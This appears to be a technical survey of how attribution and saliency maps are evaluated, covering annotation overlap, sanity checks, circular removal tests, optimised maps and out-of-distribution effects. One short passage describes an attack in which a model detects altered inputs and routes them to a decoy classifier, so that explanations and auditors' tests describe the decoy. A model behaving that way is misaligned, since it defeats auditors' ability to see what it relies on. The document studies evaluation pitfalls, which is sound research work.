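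A map that highlighted only the triangle would find three of the house's six edges, a recall of 0.5. GNNExplainer, a widely used method, had a recall of 0.51 for shoulder nodes when Himmelhuber and colleagues kept its six highest-ranked edges. This score doesn't show whether the method failed or correctly left out edges that the network didn't need. There is more reason to blame the map for top nodes. Recall was higher there (0.65), but the network's prediction changed in 66% of cases when it received only those six edges. Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest testing several candidate motifs on the trained network and using the best one as the standard, instead of assuming that the house is the right one.

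*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) scored the supposedly correct answers as maps, using a version of sufficiency in which 1 is best. On all but one of the datasets with known answers, the correct answer scored only about 0.5. On a dataset of handwritten digits, a map that reversed the correct answer did best. Amara and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the networks relied on other edges or the cut-down graphs disrupted their predictions.

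Part of the difficulty is that "ground truth" has two meanings, which Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) separate in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*: the features responsible for the label in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model has learned a spurious correlation. A planted motif is ground truth only in the first sense, but a faithful map should match the second. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) deliberately makes the two differ by training a network on graphs in which the type of motif is correlated with the type of graph it is attached to. A good map of that network should expose the bias, even if it then overlaps less with the motif.

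### High overlap from maps that barely depend on the model

High overlap with annotations can be misleading too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that maps from some popular methods looked much like an edge map. An edge map does not depend on the model, yet one overlapped well with annotations in tests by Kuturin and colleagues.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested whether maps change when the model does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has lost what it learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change a great deal.

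Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed when layers were randomized. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop maps to get a sharper picture, did too. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but positive and negative scores changed places, so the rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero when signs were included.

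Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0. Its map would have agreed well with an outline of the digit, even though the network could not recognise digits.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images may have produced the result. A handwritten digit on a black background is the only object in the image, so even a random network's output depends on it. The correct map may then be the same for the trained and random networks, so a method shouldn't fail the check for producing matching maps. They suspected a similar effect in ImageNet photographs, which tend to show one centred object.

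They designed tasks in which the right maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. Both networks were 99% accurate, and Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first and the added shape for the second. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both.

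This evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it shows that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned. Overlap scores are still a concern. When an image contains a single object, as many images used in annotation-based checks do, a Guided Backprop map can look the same for a trained network and a random one, so its overlap with the object is weak evidence about either network.

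Later work also questions how to measure whether a map has changed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder and colleagues, 2022) showed that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because randomizing layers from the top down preserves some of the input's structure, according to *Playing the network backward* (2026).

The choice of similarity measure can reverse the conclusion. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a medical image classifier that produces its own map. Randomizing all the weights produced a map whose cosine similarity with the original was 0.963, where 1 means that the scores are in exactly the same proportions. But the rank correlation between the two maps was negative, and the overlap of their top 10% of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for maps whose scores are positive and nearly equal across regions.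 For example, the maps (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.25, 0.25, 0.26) rank their regions in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.998.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports such a disagreement for its own method, SplitLRP. After the last three layers of a network were randomized, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 1.00 in some versions, which would mean a clear failure. But a measure of visual structure was only 0.45 to 0.56, which suggests the maps changed substantially.

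Even a clear pass would be limited evidence. Sarpong and Commey call such tests necessary but not sufficient. Grad-CAM, for example, passed the test of Adebayo and colleagues, and its maps responded when Baniecki and colleagues retrained the X-ray network. But a map can respond to new weights without correctly showing what they do.

### When overlap is a fair test

Supporters of annotation-based checks can accept most of these findings and still defend overlap as a test of the model and the map together. A hospital that wants software to detect a lesion and point to it needs both the model and the map to work. If the highlighted region is regularly wrong, the hospital has good reason to reject the software, even if it doesn't know which of the two failed. This is close to what Baniecki and colleagues recommend.

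The defence is stronger when a system fails the check than when it passes. A system that diagnosed disease from the hospital marker and displayed an edge map could still pass if the edges overlapped the annotated lesion. The hospital would have to test separately whether the diagnosis depends on the lesion, for example with X-rays from another hospital.

When several maps explain the same network, any fault in the network is the same for all of them, so differences in their scores come from the methods. But the comparison doesn't show whether a higher score means a better map. Map 1 and Map 2 explain the same prediction of the same model, and the worse map has the higher overlap with the annotations.

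Overlap with human annotations is a fair test of the map alone once researchers know that the model relies on the marked region and little else. In Yona and Greenfeld's espresso task, a network could reach high accuracy only by using the right photograph, so a map that highlighted the baboon would be wrong. Akhavan Rahnama prefers models that people can read directly, such as logistic regression, where each feature adds its weight times its value to the log-odds of the answer. With weights of 2 and −1 and values of 1 and 3, the features contribute 2 and −3, so a map that disagrees with these numbers is wrong. The main drawback, which Akhavan Rahnama concedes, is that a method that explains logistic regression well may still fail on a deep network.

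## Whether checking against predictions is circular

A researcher who distrusts annotations as a standard can instead score a map by the model's own behaviour, but critics call this circular. They use the word for four different complaints. The first is that the check uses the same model that the map describes. The second is that the map and the test may perform the same calculation, so they must agree. The third is that the map's designer may have tuned it to do well on the test. The fourth is that some checks compare two outputs of one model, which may share a mistake. Using the same model is harmless, but each of the other problems can make a good score nearly uninformative.

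### Consulting the model

An attribution map is a claim about a particular model, so that model's behaviour is the right evidence for or against it. Using this evidence is no more circular than testing a claim about a bridge by putting weight on the bridge.

Checking a map against predictions is circular when it uses the same observation twice. For example, an occlusion map of an X-ray already contains the model's score for the image without the hospital marker, so a test that only looks up that score again adds no evidence.

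*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) describes a related difference between testing a classifier and testing a map. Researchers test a classifier against labels it has no access to, but a method that makes maps usually has access to everything the test will use, including the input, the model and the scoring rule.

### When the map and the test perform the same calculation

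Ju and colleagues argue that every removal test is itself an attribution method. If an AOPC test removes a single word, the drop it measures equals the score that leave-one-out gives that word. Grading other maps by this test would therefore measure how closely they resemble leave-one-out, and that resemblance amounts to faithfulness only if leave-one-out is the right standard.

To show that this matters in practice, they trained BERT to judge sentences from film reviews and compared leave-one-out with two other methods of explaining its answers. Marg replaces a word with likely alternatives from a language model and averages the results. HEDGE divides the sentence into smaller and smaller pieces and scores each piece by replacing all the other words with a meaningless padding token. The table gives the area under the curve of the model's score as the test alters more of the sentence.

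| What the test does | Better when | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the top-ranked words | low | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replaces the top-ranked words with likely ones | low | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
| Pads the lowest-ranked words | high | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles its own procedure. Replacing the area with AOPC doesn't change which method scores best on each test. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers can make any of the three methods look best and should stop using such tests to compare methods.

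The first conclusion is right, but the second goes too far. The last row changes more than the way of removing words. It hides the words that a map ranks lowest and gives a high score if the prediction holds, so it tests sufficiency, and a map can do well on that test and poorly on the other two. Deletion concerns what the model would answer if the word were missing, while replacement concerns what it would answer if a typical word stood in its place. These are different facts about the model, so two accurate maps could differ. HEDGE came last whether the test deleted the top-ranked words or replaced them, so someone who wants to know which words the prediction depends on has some reason to prefer either of the other methods. The results do rule out calling one of the three methods the most faithful without naming the kind of removal.

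Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, repeat the charge and add that the makers of the M4 benchmark had conceded it for LIME, which works much like some of the tests that scored it. For their own application, disease detection from chest X-rays, they want a physician to review every explanation before a patient receives the result. This may catch absurd maps, but a physician can judge only plausibility, meaning whether the highlighted region makes medical sense, and cannot see whether the model used that region.

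A method that resembles the test has an advantage, but it does not always score best. Zhou and Shah measured comprehensiveness on a film-review classifier by deleting words, just as occlusion (their name for leave-one-out) does. Occlusion scored 0.509, well behind LIME at 0.682. It also came second in the deletion test in *AnswerMap*, although both the method and the test grey out cells of the same grid. In both studies, occlusion removed parts one at a time while the test removed several together, so it could still score poorly.

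There are two tests that leave no such room. Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion is optimal on both by definition:

- The rank test removes each word on its own and measures the rank correlation between the resulting falls and the map's scores. Occlusion's scores are those falls, so its correlation is exactly 1. LIME's was 0.527.
- The flip test removes the word that the map ranks highest and counts how often the model's decision changes. Occlusion ranks the word with the largest fall highest, so no other map can change more decisions. It changed 26.4%, against 25.5% for LIME and 3.4% for a random ranking.

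The flip result is guaranteed only for models with two classes. With three or more, the word whose removal most lowers the predicted class's score may not be the one whose removal makes another class score higher. Any model would produce a correlation of 1, so that result gives no information about this classifier. The 26.4% flip rate is specific to this classifier and means that in about three texts out of four, no single word's removal changes the prediction.

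Other tests have built-in winners too. One common check is whether a map's scores add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for a reference input. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods with this property by design, such as Integrated Gradients, pass automatically. They also give the formula for the map that minimises infidelity, once a researcher has chosen the random changes I:

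φ* = E[ I Iᵀ ]⁻¹ · E[ I · ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]

The first factor accounts for how often features change together, and the second for how far the score falls when they do. Together they give an ordinary least-squares fit, which assigns one number to each feature so that the sums come as close as possible to the observed falls. Anyone who accepts infidelity for a given I as the measure of quality can therefore compute the map that scores best.

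### When two features can replace each other

A map that cannot fail a test may still be accurate. Occlusion correctly states what happens when each part disappears on its own. It misleads when readers take it to mean more than that. The version of the invented X-ray model in which either the lesion L or the hospital marker K is enough for a diagnosis shows how:

score = 0.05 + 0.85 · max(L, K)

The full image scores 0.90, and removing any single region leaves that score unchanged. Occlusion therefore gives every region a value of zero, which exactly matches the effect of each single removal. But removing both the lesion and the marker lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.05. Someone who reads the map as additive, and so sums the two regions' values to predict the effect of removing both, would have predicted no drop.

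The error has practical consequences because this model would give a healthy patient a disease score of 0.90 if the marker were in the picture, but the occlusion map does not show that the marker matters. The same error occurs with text. In Zhou and Shah's example, the review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", deleting any one word of praise leaves two others.

The next table compares occlusion with two other maps of the same prediction. Shapley values split the drop of 0.85 equally between the lesion and the marker. The least-squares map uses the formula above with three equally likely changes: removing the lesion, removing the marker, and removing both.

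| Map | Score for lesion and for marker | Infidelity, single removals | Infidelity, all three removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 each | 0 | 0.241 |
| Shapley values | 0.425 each | 0.181 | 0.120 |
| Least squares | 0.283 each | 0.080 | 0.080 |

Occlusion is perfect if the test removes only one region at a time, but the worst of the three if the test also removes the lesion and the marker together. The problem also shows up in the deletion test, even though that test uses the same grey squares as occlusion. Occlusion gives all four regions the same score, so the deletion test has to remove them in an arbitrary order. Occlusion's expected mean score is therefore 0.62, the same as a random map's, while a map that ranks the lesion and the marker first gets 0.39.

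None of the three maps is satisfactory. Even the least-squares map predicts a fall of 0.28 when either region is removed alone, which in fact has no effect, and a fall of 0.57 when both are removed, where the true figure is 0.85. A map with one number per region cannot show that either region is enough on its own. A researcher who finds such a case should report the effect of removing both regions alongside the map.

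### Maps built to win the test

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of a map, a researcher could skip methods like LIME and search directly for the map with the best score. Zhou and Shah tried this on a classifier of film-review sentences. They maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaging each over every possible number of words removed or kept. Both measures depend only on how a map ranks the words, but the average sentence has 19 words, which can be ranked in about 10¹⁷ ways, far too many to try.

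They therefore used beam search, which builds the ranking one place at a time. It tries each word in first place and keeps up to 100 of the best beginnings. It extends each of these with every remaining word, keeps the best 100 again, and continues until every word has a rank. The search can score an incomplete ranking because both measures are sums over the steps.

The last column of the table reports a different test, in which the researchers removed words in order of rank until the decision changed.

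| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Difference | Words removed before the decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 36.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 | 39.6% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | 40.6% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 54.5% |
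| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 72.3% |

SHAP here estimates Shapley values for the words. Beam search scored best on the measure it optimised, as expected. It was also slightly faster than LIME, taking 4.37 seconds per sentence against 4.75. A version that kept only one partial solution at each step reached 0.697 in 0.38 seconds.

A map tuned to one test may do poorly on others. Beam search needed the fewest removals to change the decision, but this is weak evidence against that concern, because the test, like comprehensiveness, removes words from the top of the ranking. On the flip test, beam search was close behind occlusion and LIME, at 25.0%. On the rank test, its correlation was 0.438, below LIME's 0.527.

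A random ranking did best in one further test, which measured how steadily the score rises as words are restored from least to most important. Zhou and Shah trace this to a flaw in the test, which penalises an early drop in the score. A good ranking causes such a drop because it puts words that count against the prediction last, so they are restored first.

A search could also exploit quirks of the classifier, for instance by ranking a word highly because removing it happens to disrupt the model's prediction for one odd fragment of the sentence. To test for this, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the rankings. If the high scores had depended on such quirks, small changes in order should have destroyed them. Beam search's performance dropped slightly more than that of the other methods on two measures, but it still outperformed them even when the noise reordered many words.

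They also tested the maps where they knew which words mattered. They gave the reviews random labels and then planted words that revealed the label, so a classifier could do well only by using the planted words. Precision is the share of those words that the map ranked at the top.

| What revealed the label | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An added word, in both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
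| An added sentence, in both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| An added sentence, in one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Substituted words, in both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Substituted words, in one class only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Beam search did about as well as LIME overall. Its advantage was clearest when only one class had an added sentence. Deleting that sentence turns the text into a normal example of the other class, so the search's deletions closely match how the classifier tells the classes apart. When the label depended on which of two small words the text contained, such as "a" or "the", deleting the word did not produce an example of the other class, and beam search lost its advantage. Tuning a map to these measures therefore did little harm here, but it helped only when deletion could turn an example of one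 class into an example of the other.

The results for image classifiers are much less reassuring. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised maps for the insertion test by adjusting a nested series of masks until the visible part of the image gave the highest possible score. To measure how much the insertion score depended on what the network normally uses, they took the intact photograph and switched off the internal channels that mattered most to the prediction, one after another, until the class probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. These are their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

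| Map | Insertion (high is better) | Deletion (low is better) | Insertion score left with channels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.516 | 0.149 | 41% |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% |
| Optimised with restraint | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% |

The optimised maps have by far the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. They also keep most of their insertion score when the channels that supported the original prediction are switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels makes almost no difference to any method, so the number of channels removed does not explain the gap. The optimised maps apparently lead the network to the right class through different channels.

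Zhang and McMillan then gave the optimiser an all-black image and a target class. The optimiser got the network to predict that class for 92.8% to 100% of targets, depending on the convolutional network. The image contained no object, so the masks must have created a pattern that the network classified as the target. This does not prove that the optimiser did the same on every photograph, but together with the poor deletion scores, it is good reason to distrust a high insertion score on its own.

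The restrained version blocks any change that would move the network's internal values further from those for the intact photograph. It almost never produced a class from a black image, and its insertion score was still better than those of the established methods. Zhang and McMillan caution that their channel measure can rank maps but gives no threshold for calling a map faithful. A related measure for a vision transformer did not separate the unrestrained maps from those of two ordinary methods.

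Optimisation did little damage in one study and a lot in the other, probably because the tests left it different amounts of freedom. Beam search could only order about 19 whole words, and it had to satisfy both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The image optimiser could adjust the masking of every pixel and had to satisfy only the insertion test. More freedom and fewer constraints make it easier to find a high score unrelated to the original prediction.

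Optimising for the test is now an accepted way of making maps. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. Sorting pixels is not differentiable, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. During training they also rank regions instead of single pixels and vary the grid, partly to prevent the network from exploiting pixel-level artefacts. The trained network makes a map for a new image in one pass. A good deletion score on a new image is stronger evidence than one obtained by searching on that same image, because the network has to generalise. But the network was still trained to do well on this test, so the score needs support from a different test.

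Zhou and Shah conclude more broadly that every test of attribution maps implies a definition of importance and vice versa, which they call a duality. A test defines importance by the map that scores best on it. To turn a definition into a test, one computes the map it prescribes and measures how far other maps are from it. If LIME were the standard, for example, LIME would always score best. On this view, the usual practice of basing a method on one principle and evaluating it on another needs a justification that papers rarely give.

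The duality is logically correct, but it doesn't make all tests equally good. Distance from LIME's numbers matters only to someone who already cares about LIME. Comprehensiveness measures whether the prediction would survive without certain words, which a user may want to know for its own sake. If that is all the user wants to know, a map with the highest possible comprehensiveness answers the question, and computing it directly isn't cheating. Optimising the score becomes a problem when it is supposed to indicate something else, such as how the model reached its original prediction. Zhou and Shah would prefer to judge maps by whether they measurably help people, for example to find spurious correlations.

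### Two outputs that may share a mistake

The agreement test in *AnswerMap* scores a map built from a model's answers at the point the same model gives as the object's location. *AnswerMap* argues that both express the model's belief about where the object is, so a faithful map should be high at that point.

How much the agreement proves depends on whether the two outputs err independently. Suppose that the map's peak and the point each miss the region that the answer depended on in 30% of images. If the misses are independent and scattered over the other 63 cells of an 8 by 8 grid, the two will agree on a wrong cell in only about 0.14% of images, so when they agree, both are right 99.7% of the time. But if they always miss together, in the same cell, they will agree in every image and be wrong in 30% of them.

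When one model is asked nearly the same question twice, its two outputs are probably closer to the second case. The controls with a blank or wrong image cannot rule out a mistake that both outputs share about the real image. For example, both may locate the cow even though the answer depended on the grass.

Disagreement between the map and the point is also hard to interpret. For Lingshu-7B, the map was more accurate than the point. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the point was inside the correct box 94.5% of the time on one dataset, compared with 67.5% for the map's location. Determining which output was wrong required human boxes. The paper's deletion test is better evidence of what the model relies on, since an answer that depended on the grass would probably stay the same if the cow were removed.

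A map and a removal test can also share a mistake. Ju and colleagues describe an attack in which a model contains a detector for altered inputs, which sends normal sentences to the real classifier and sentences with a missing word to a decoy. Leave-one-out then describes the decoy, and so would a deletion test that the detector recognised. The two could agree perfectly while both were wrong about the real classifier. Ju and colleagues consider such attacks a minor concern for anyone who can inspect the model's structure. A laboratory can do this with its own model, but an outside auditor may have access only to the model's outputs.

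### What makes a check informative

These cases suggest that a check is informative to the degree that an unfaithful map could fail it. The rank test is uninformative for an occlusion map because that map gets a perfect score on every model. The deletion test gives some information about the same map, since the map sometimes scores no better than chance. For an optimised map, a check is less informative the more easily the optimiser could have reached the same score without finding what the model uses.

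The criterion only makes sense once a researcher has said what the map is supposed to get right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance. One of its two conditions is that the scores predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance. The occlusion map of the model with the interchangeable lesion and marker meets this condition for single removals but not for pairs, so there is no need to argue about whether the map is faithful in general.

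The first of three precautions is to test a map on removals that played no part in making it. A map made from single removals should be tested on pairs and larger groups, and one made from random masks on new masks, preferably of another shape. Even a 19-word sentence has 524,288 possible subsets of words, so the researcher has to test a sample. In the framework of Shanklin and colleagues, the model's scores may not be used again to choose which altered inputs to compare. They adopt the rule to keep the parts of an evaluation separate, but it also protects against circularity, because a researcher who picked removals after seeing the results could make almost any map look good.

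It also helps to remove parts of the input in more than one way. If one map beats another both when words are deleted and when they are replaced, the result is unlikely to come from the map resembling one of the tests. In the experiment by Ju and colleagues, HEDGE came last either way, but the order of the other two methods changed. For images, parts could be covered with grey squares, blurred, or filled in realistically.

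Model-blind controls are good at revealing broken tests, as the random ranking did for Zhou and Shah. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing removal tests often do not clearly separate established methods from random maps. The paper supports its own metric partly with a user study, in which the metric's ranking of methods came closer to people's preferences. That is evidence of plausibility and cannot settle whether the metric measures faithfulness. Controls also don't catch maps optimised for a test, because a map tuned to the insertion test will easily beat random noise. A second test that the optimiser did not target is more useful for such maps. Deletion scores, for example, would have been enough to raise suspicion about Zhang and McMillan's maps.

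Even with these precautions, the results apply only to the kinds of removal tested. Several kinds may also fail for the same reason, since deleted words, grey squares and blur can all produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. *AttributionLab* (2023) simulated this problem in a setting where the researchers had designed the correct attribution. When removal created inputs that the network had not seen, the rankings of methods by removal tests agreed substantially less with the rankings based on the designed attribution. A map can therefore get a misleading score even when the removals are entirely new and the test is not circular.

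## Whether removing parts of an input shows what the model used

An image classifier needs a complete grid of pixels, so a researcher who removes a lesion from an X-ray must fill the space with grey, blur or invented tissue. If the model's score then falls, the model may have been using the lesion. But the fill itself may also have lowered the score, because an X-ray with a grey square in it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data.

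Suppose the invented X-ray model's score drops by 0.10 whenever a grey square covers the ribs, only because a hole in the ribs looks strange. Removing the ribs then lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.80, so a map that highlights them looks partly right, even though the ribs contributed nothing to the score of the intact image.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the damage can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information a network needs, and the first network failed largely because it had never seen such pictures. Sarpong and Commey cite this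 study as showing that damage can entirely explain a map's apparent faithfulness. Hooker and colleagues made the weaker claim that nobody can separate the damage from the loss of evidence without retraining.

Researchers have since tried several remedies, and each changes either the model or the meaning of "removed".

### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues called their remedy ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked 10% to 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If a map is good, the new networks should be much less accurate, because the pixels they needed are gone. The method takes a great deal of computation. To test 18 ways of making maps on three collections of photographs, they produced 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on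 each.

Three popular methods, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did worse than a random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal, although they had seemed to work when the model was not retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of several noisy copies of an image, did far better than a random ranking.

But ROAR tests a different model from the one the map explains. Suppose a classifier relies only on the lesion, in a dataset where the hospital marker predicts disease equally well. A new network trained on the X-rays with the lesions removed can learn the marker instead and be just as accurate. A map that correctly highlights the lesion would then score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features, and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last of them is removed. ROAR also evaluates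 an attribution method over a whole dataset, so it cannot check the map of one patient's X-ray.

A small demonstration in the same paper shows the difference between the two models, though not quite as Hooker and colleagues intended. They built data with 16 features that all shared a source of noise, and four of them also carried a signal about the label. They fitted a linear model and removed the 12 features without signal first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which they counted as an error of the ordinary test. With ROAR, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

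However, a linear model fitted to such data will generally use the 12 features, because they measure the shared noise and the model can subtract it. The ordinary test therefore correctly showed that this model depended on them. ROAR also correctly showed that a new model could do without them, but that result describes the data rather than the original model.

### Filling the gap from its surroundings

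Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a further problem with retraining, which is that the shape of the holes can reveal the class. Suppose a network must say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained network can then answer correctly by locating the hole, so accuracy doesn't fall and ROAR gives the good map a poor score.

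To test how much this matters in practice, they trained a network on only the masks, without any pixels from the photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks of one method. A network given the full photographs reached 85%.

Their remedy is to make the removed pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, they solve the equations for all of them together. They then ranked eight methods under different versions of the test, and the table gives the rank correlations between those versions.

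| Versions of the test compared | Average colour | Filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the average colour, the versions of the test produced rankings that had almost nothing in common. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, for example, ranked last of four related methods when the test started by removing the most important pixels, but ranked first when it started with the least important. With the better filling, it ranked first in both cases. This is good reason to doubt the rankings from ROAR. Retraining also made little difference with the better filling, so Rong and colleagues dropped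 it and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

Agreement between two versions does not prove that either is correct, and some inconsistency remained. Filling from neighbours also works best where it removes the least information. Directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging the pixels around a small hole restores much of what was removed. A large hole becomes a smooth smear, which is again unlike a real photograph.

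A generative model can fill large holes more realistically, and Sarpong and Commey consider this the principled solution, but they add that someone has to validate the generative model too. If it fills a hole in an image of a diseased lung with a new lesion, the test hasn't removed the evidence.

### Training the model on inputs with gaps

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought that Hooker and colleagues had described the problem slightly incorrectly. For any one trained model, the score clearly fell because some features were replaced. The problem is that the model's response to an unfamiliar input depends on things nobody wants explained, such as its random initial weights.

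Suppose a model learns the sentiment of single words. A removal test replaces the word with a mask token, a placeholder that never occurred in training, so the model's output for it is more or less arbitrary. If "superb" scores 0.95, and the placeholder scores 0.90 after one training run and 0.10 after another, then the importance of "superb", measured as the drop in score, is 0.05 in the first run and 0.85 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

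Their remedy is to include texts with missing words in training. For each training text, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

The test scores also changed a lot. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, LIME's comprehensiveness was 52.0 points for the ordinary models and 36.3 for those trained with gaps. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 with inputs unlike its training data. That is plausible, but the training may also have made the models rely less on any particular words, since they had to predict the label from the words that remained.

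Only someone who can train the model can use this remedy, and the explanation then applies to the newly trained version. This training also removes words at random, whereas a removal test removes the most important ones, so the inputs still differ. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee they have eliminated the influence of the model's random initial weights.

For models without such training, they compared five ways of removing words by how much accuracy the models lost. Mask tokens, and settings that stop the model from attending to a word, reduced accuracy the least. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model regularly lowered accuracy by over ten points more than the best option did. They treat the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the input is, which is doubtful for this last option. If a language model changes "a dull film" to "a good film",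 the right answer changes, so measured accuracy can fall even though the new sentence is ordinary.

By 2026, developers had trained a whole language model on text with missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, which learns by restoring masked words, so blank positions are normal input from the start. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison also reflects the model's other interpretability features, so it doesn't show how masking alone affected performance.

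### Removing words only partly

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to limit the damage by removing part of each word's representation instead of whole words. To measure "soft" comprehensiveness, they set each of the numbers that represent a word in the model to zero with a probability equal to the word's score in the map. A word with a score of 0.9 loses about 90% of its numbers, and one with a score of 0.2 loses about 20%. For soft sufficiency, the score is the probability of keeping each number. Both measures use the whole map instead of only its top words.

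Each measure was judged by how often it scored a real map above a random one for the same text. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases, against 39.4% for the ordinary version. Soft sufficiency did so in 46.2%, against 34.9% for the ordinary version. The soft versions are clearly better, but choosing at random would favour the real map half the time. These tests often fail to score a real map above a random one, though ties may explain part of the low figures, because the formulas turn every rise in the model's confidence into the same value.

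Huang and Chan (January 2026) showed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that soft measures also compare maps unfairly. A map with high scores everywhere keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test, so the model's output changes less. On film reviews, a random map kept 80 words on average, while most gradient maps kept about 20. The random map therefore had a better soft sufficiency score (0.132) than any of the six established methods tested (0.032 to 0.089).

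Huang and Chan's correction makes every map keep the same share of the text. They raise all the scores in a map to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed value π. For example, two words with scores of 0.81 and 0.09 have an average of 0.45. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The ranking of the words stays the same. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the curve.

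After the correction, the random map had the worst average sufficiency on both language models Huang and Chan tested. On comprehensiveness, it still beat three established methods on one model and two on the other. Real maps beat the random one mostly at values of π above 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need that much context to do the task or the maps rank the top words badly. They also concede that the altered inputs may still be unlike natural text. Their version randomly keeps or deletes whole words, so each input still has words missing, and only the average over 15 random tries is gradual.

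### Better scores with the same explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on the original texts. They could do this because the scores also depend on the model's predictions for texts with words removed, which are unfamiliar inputs.

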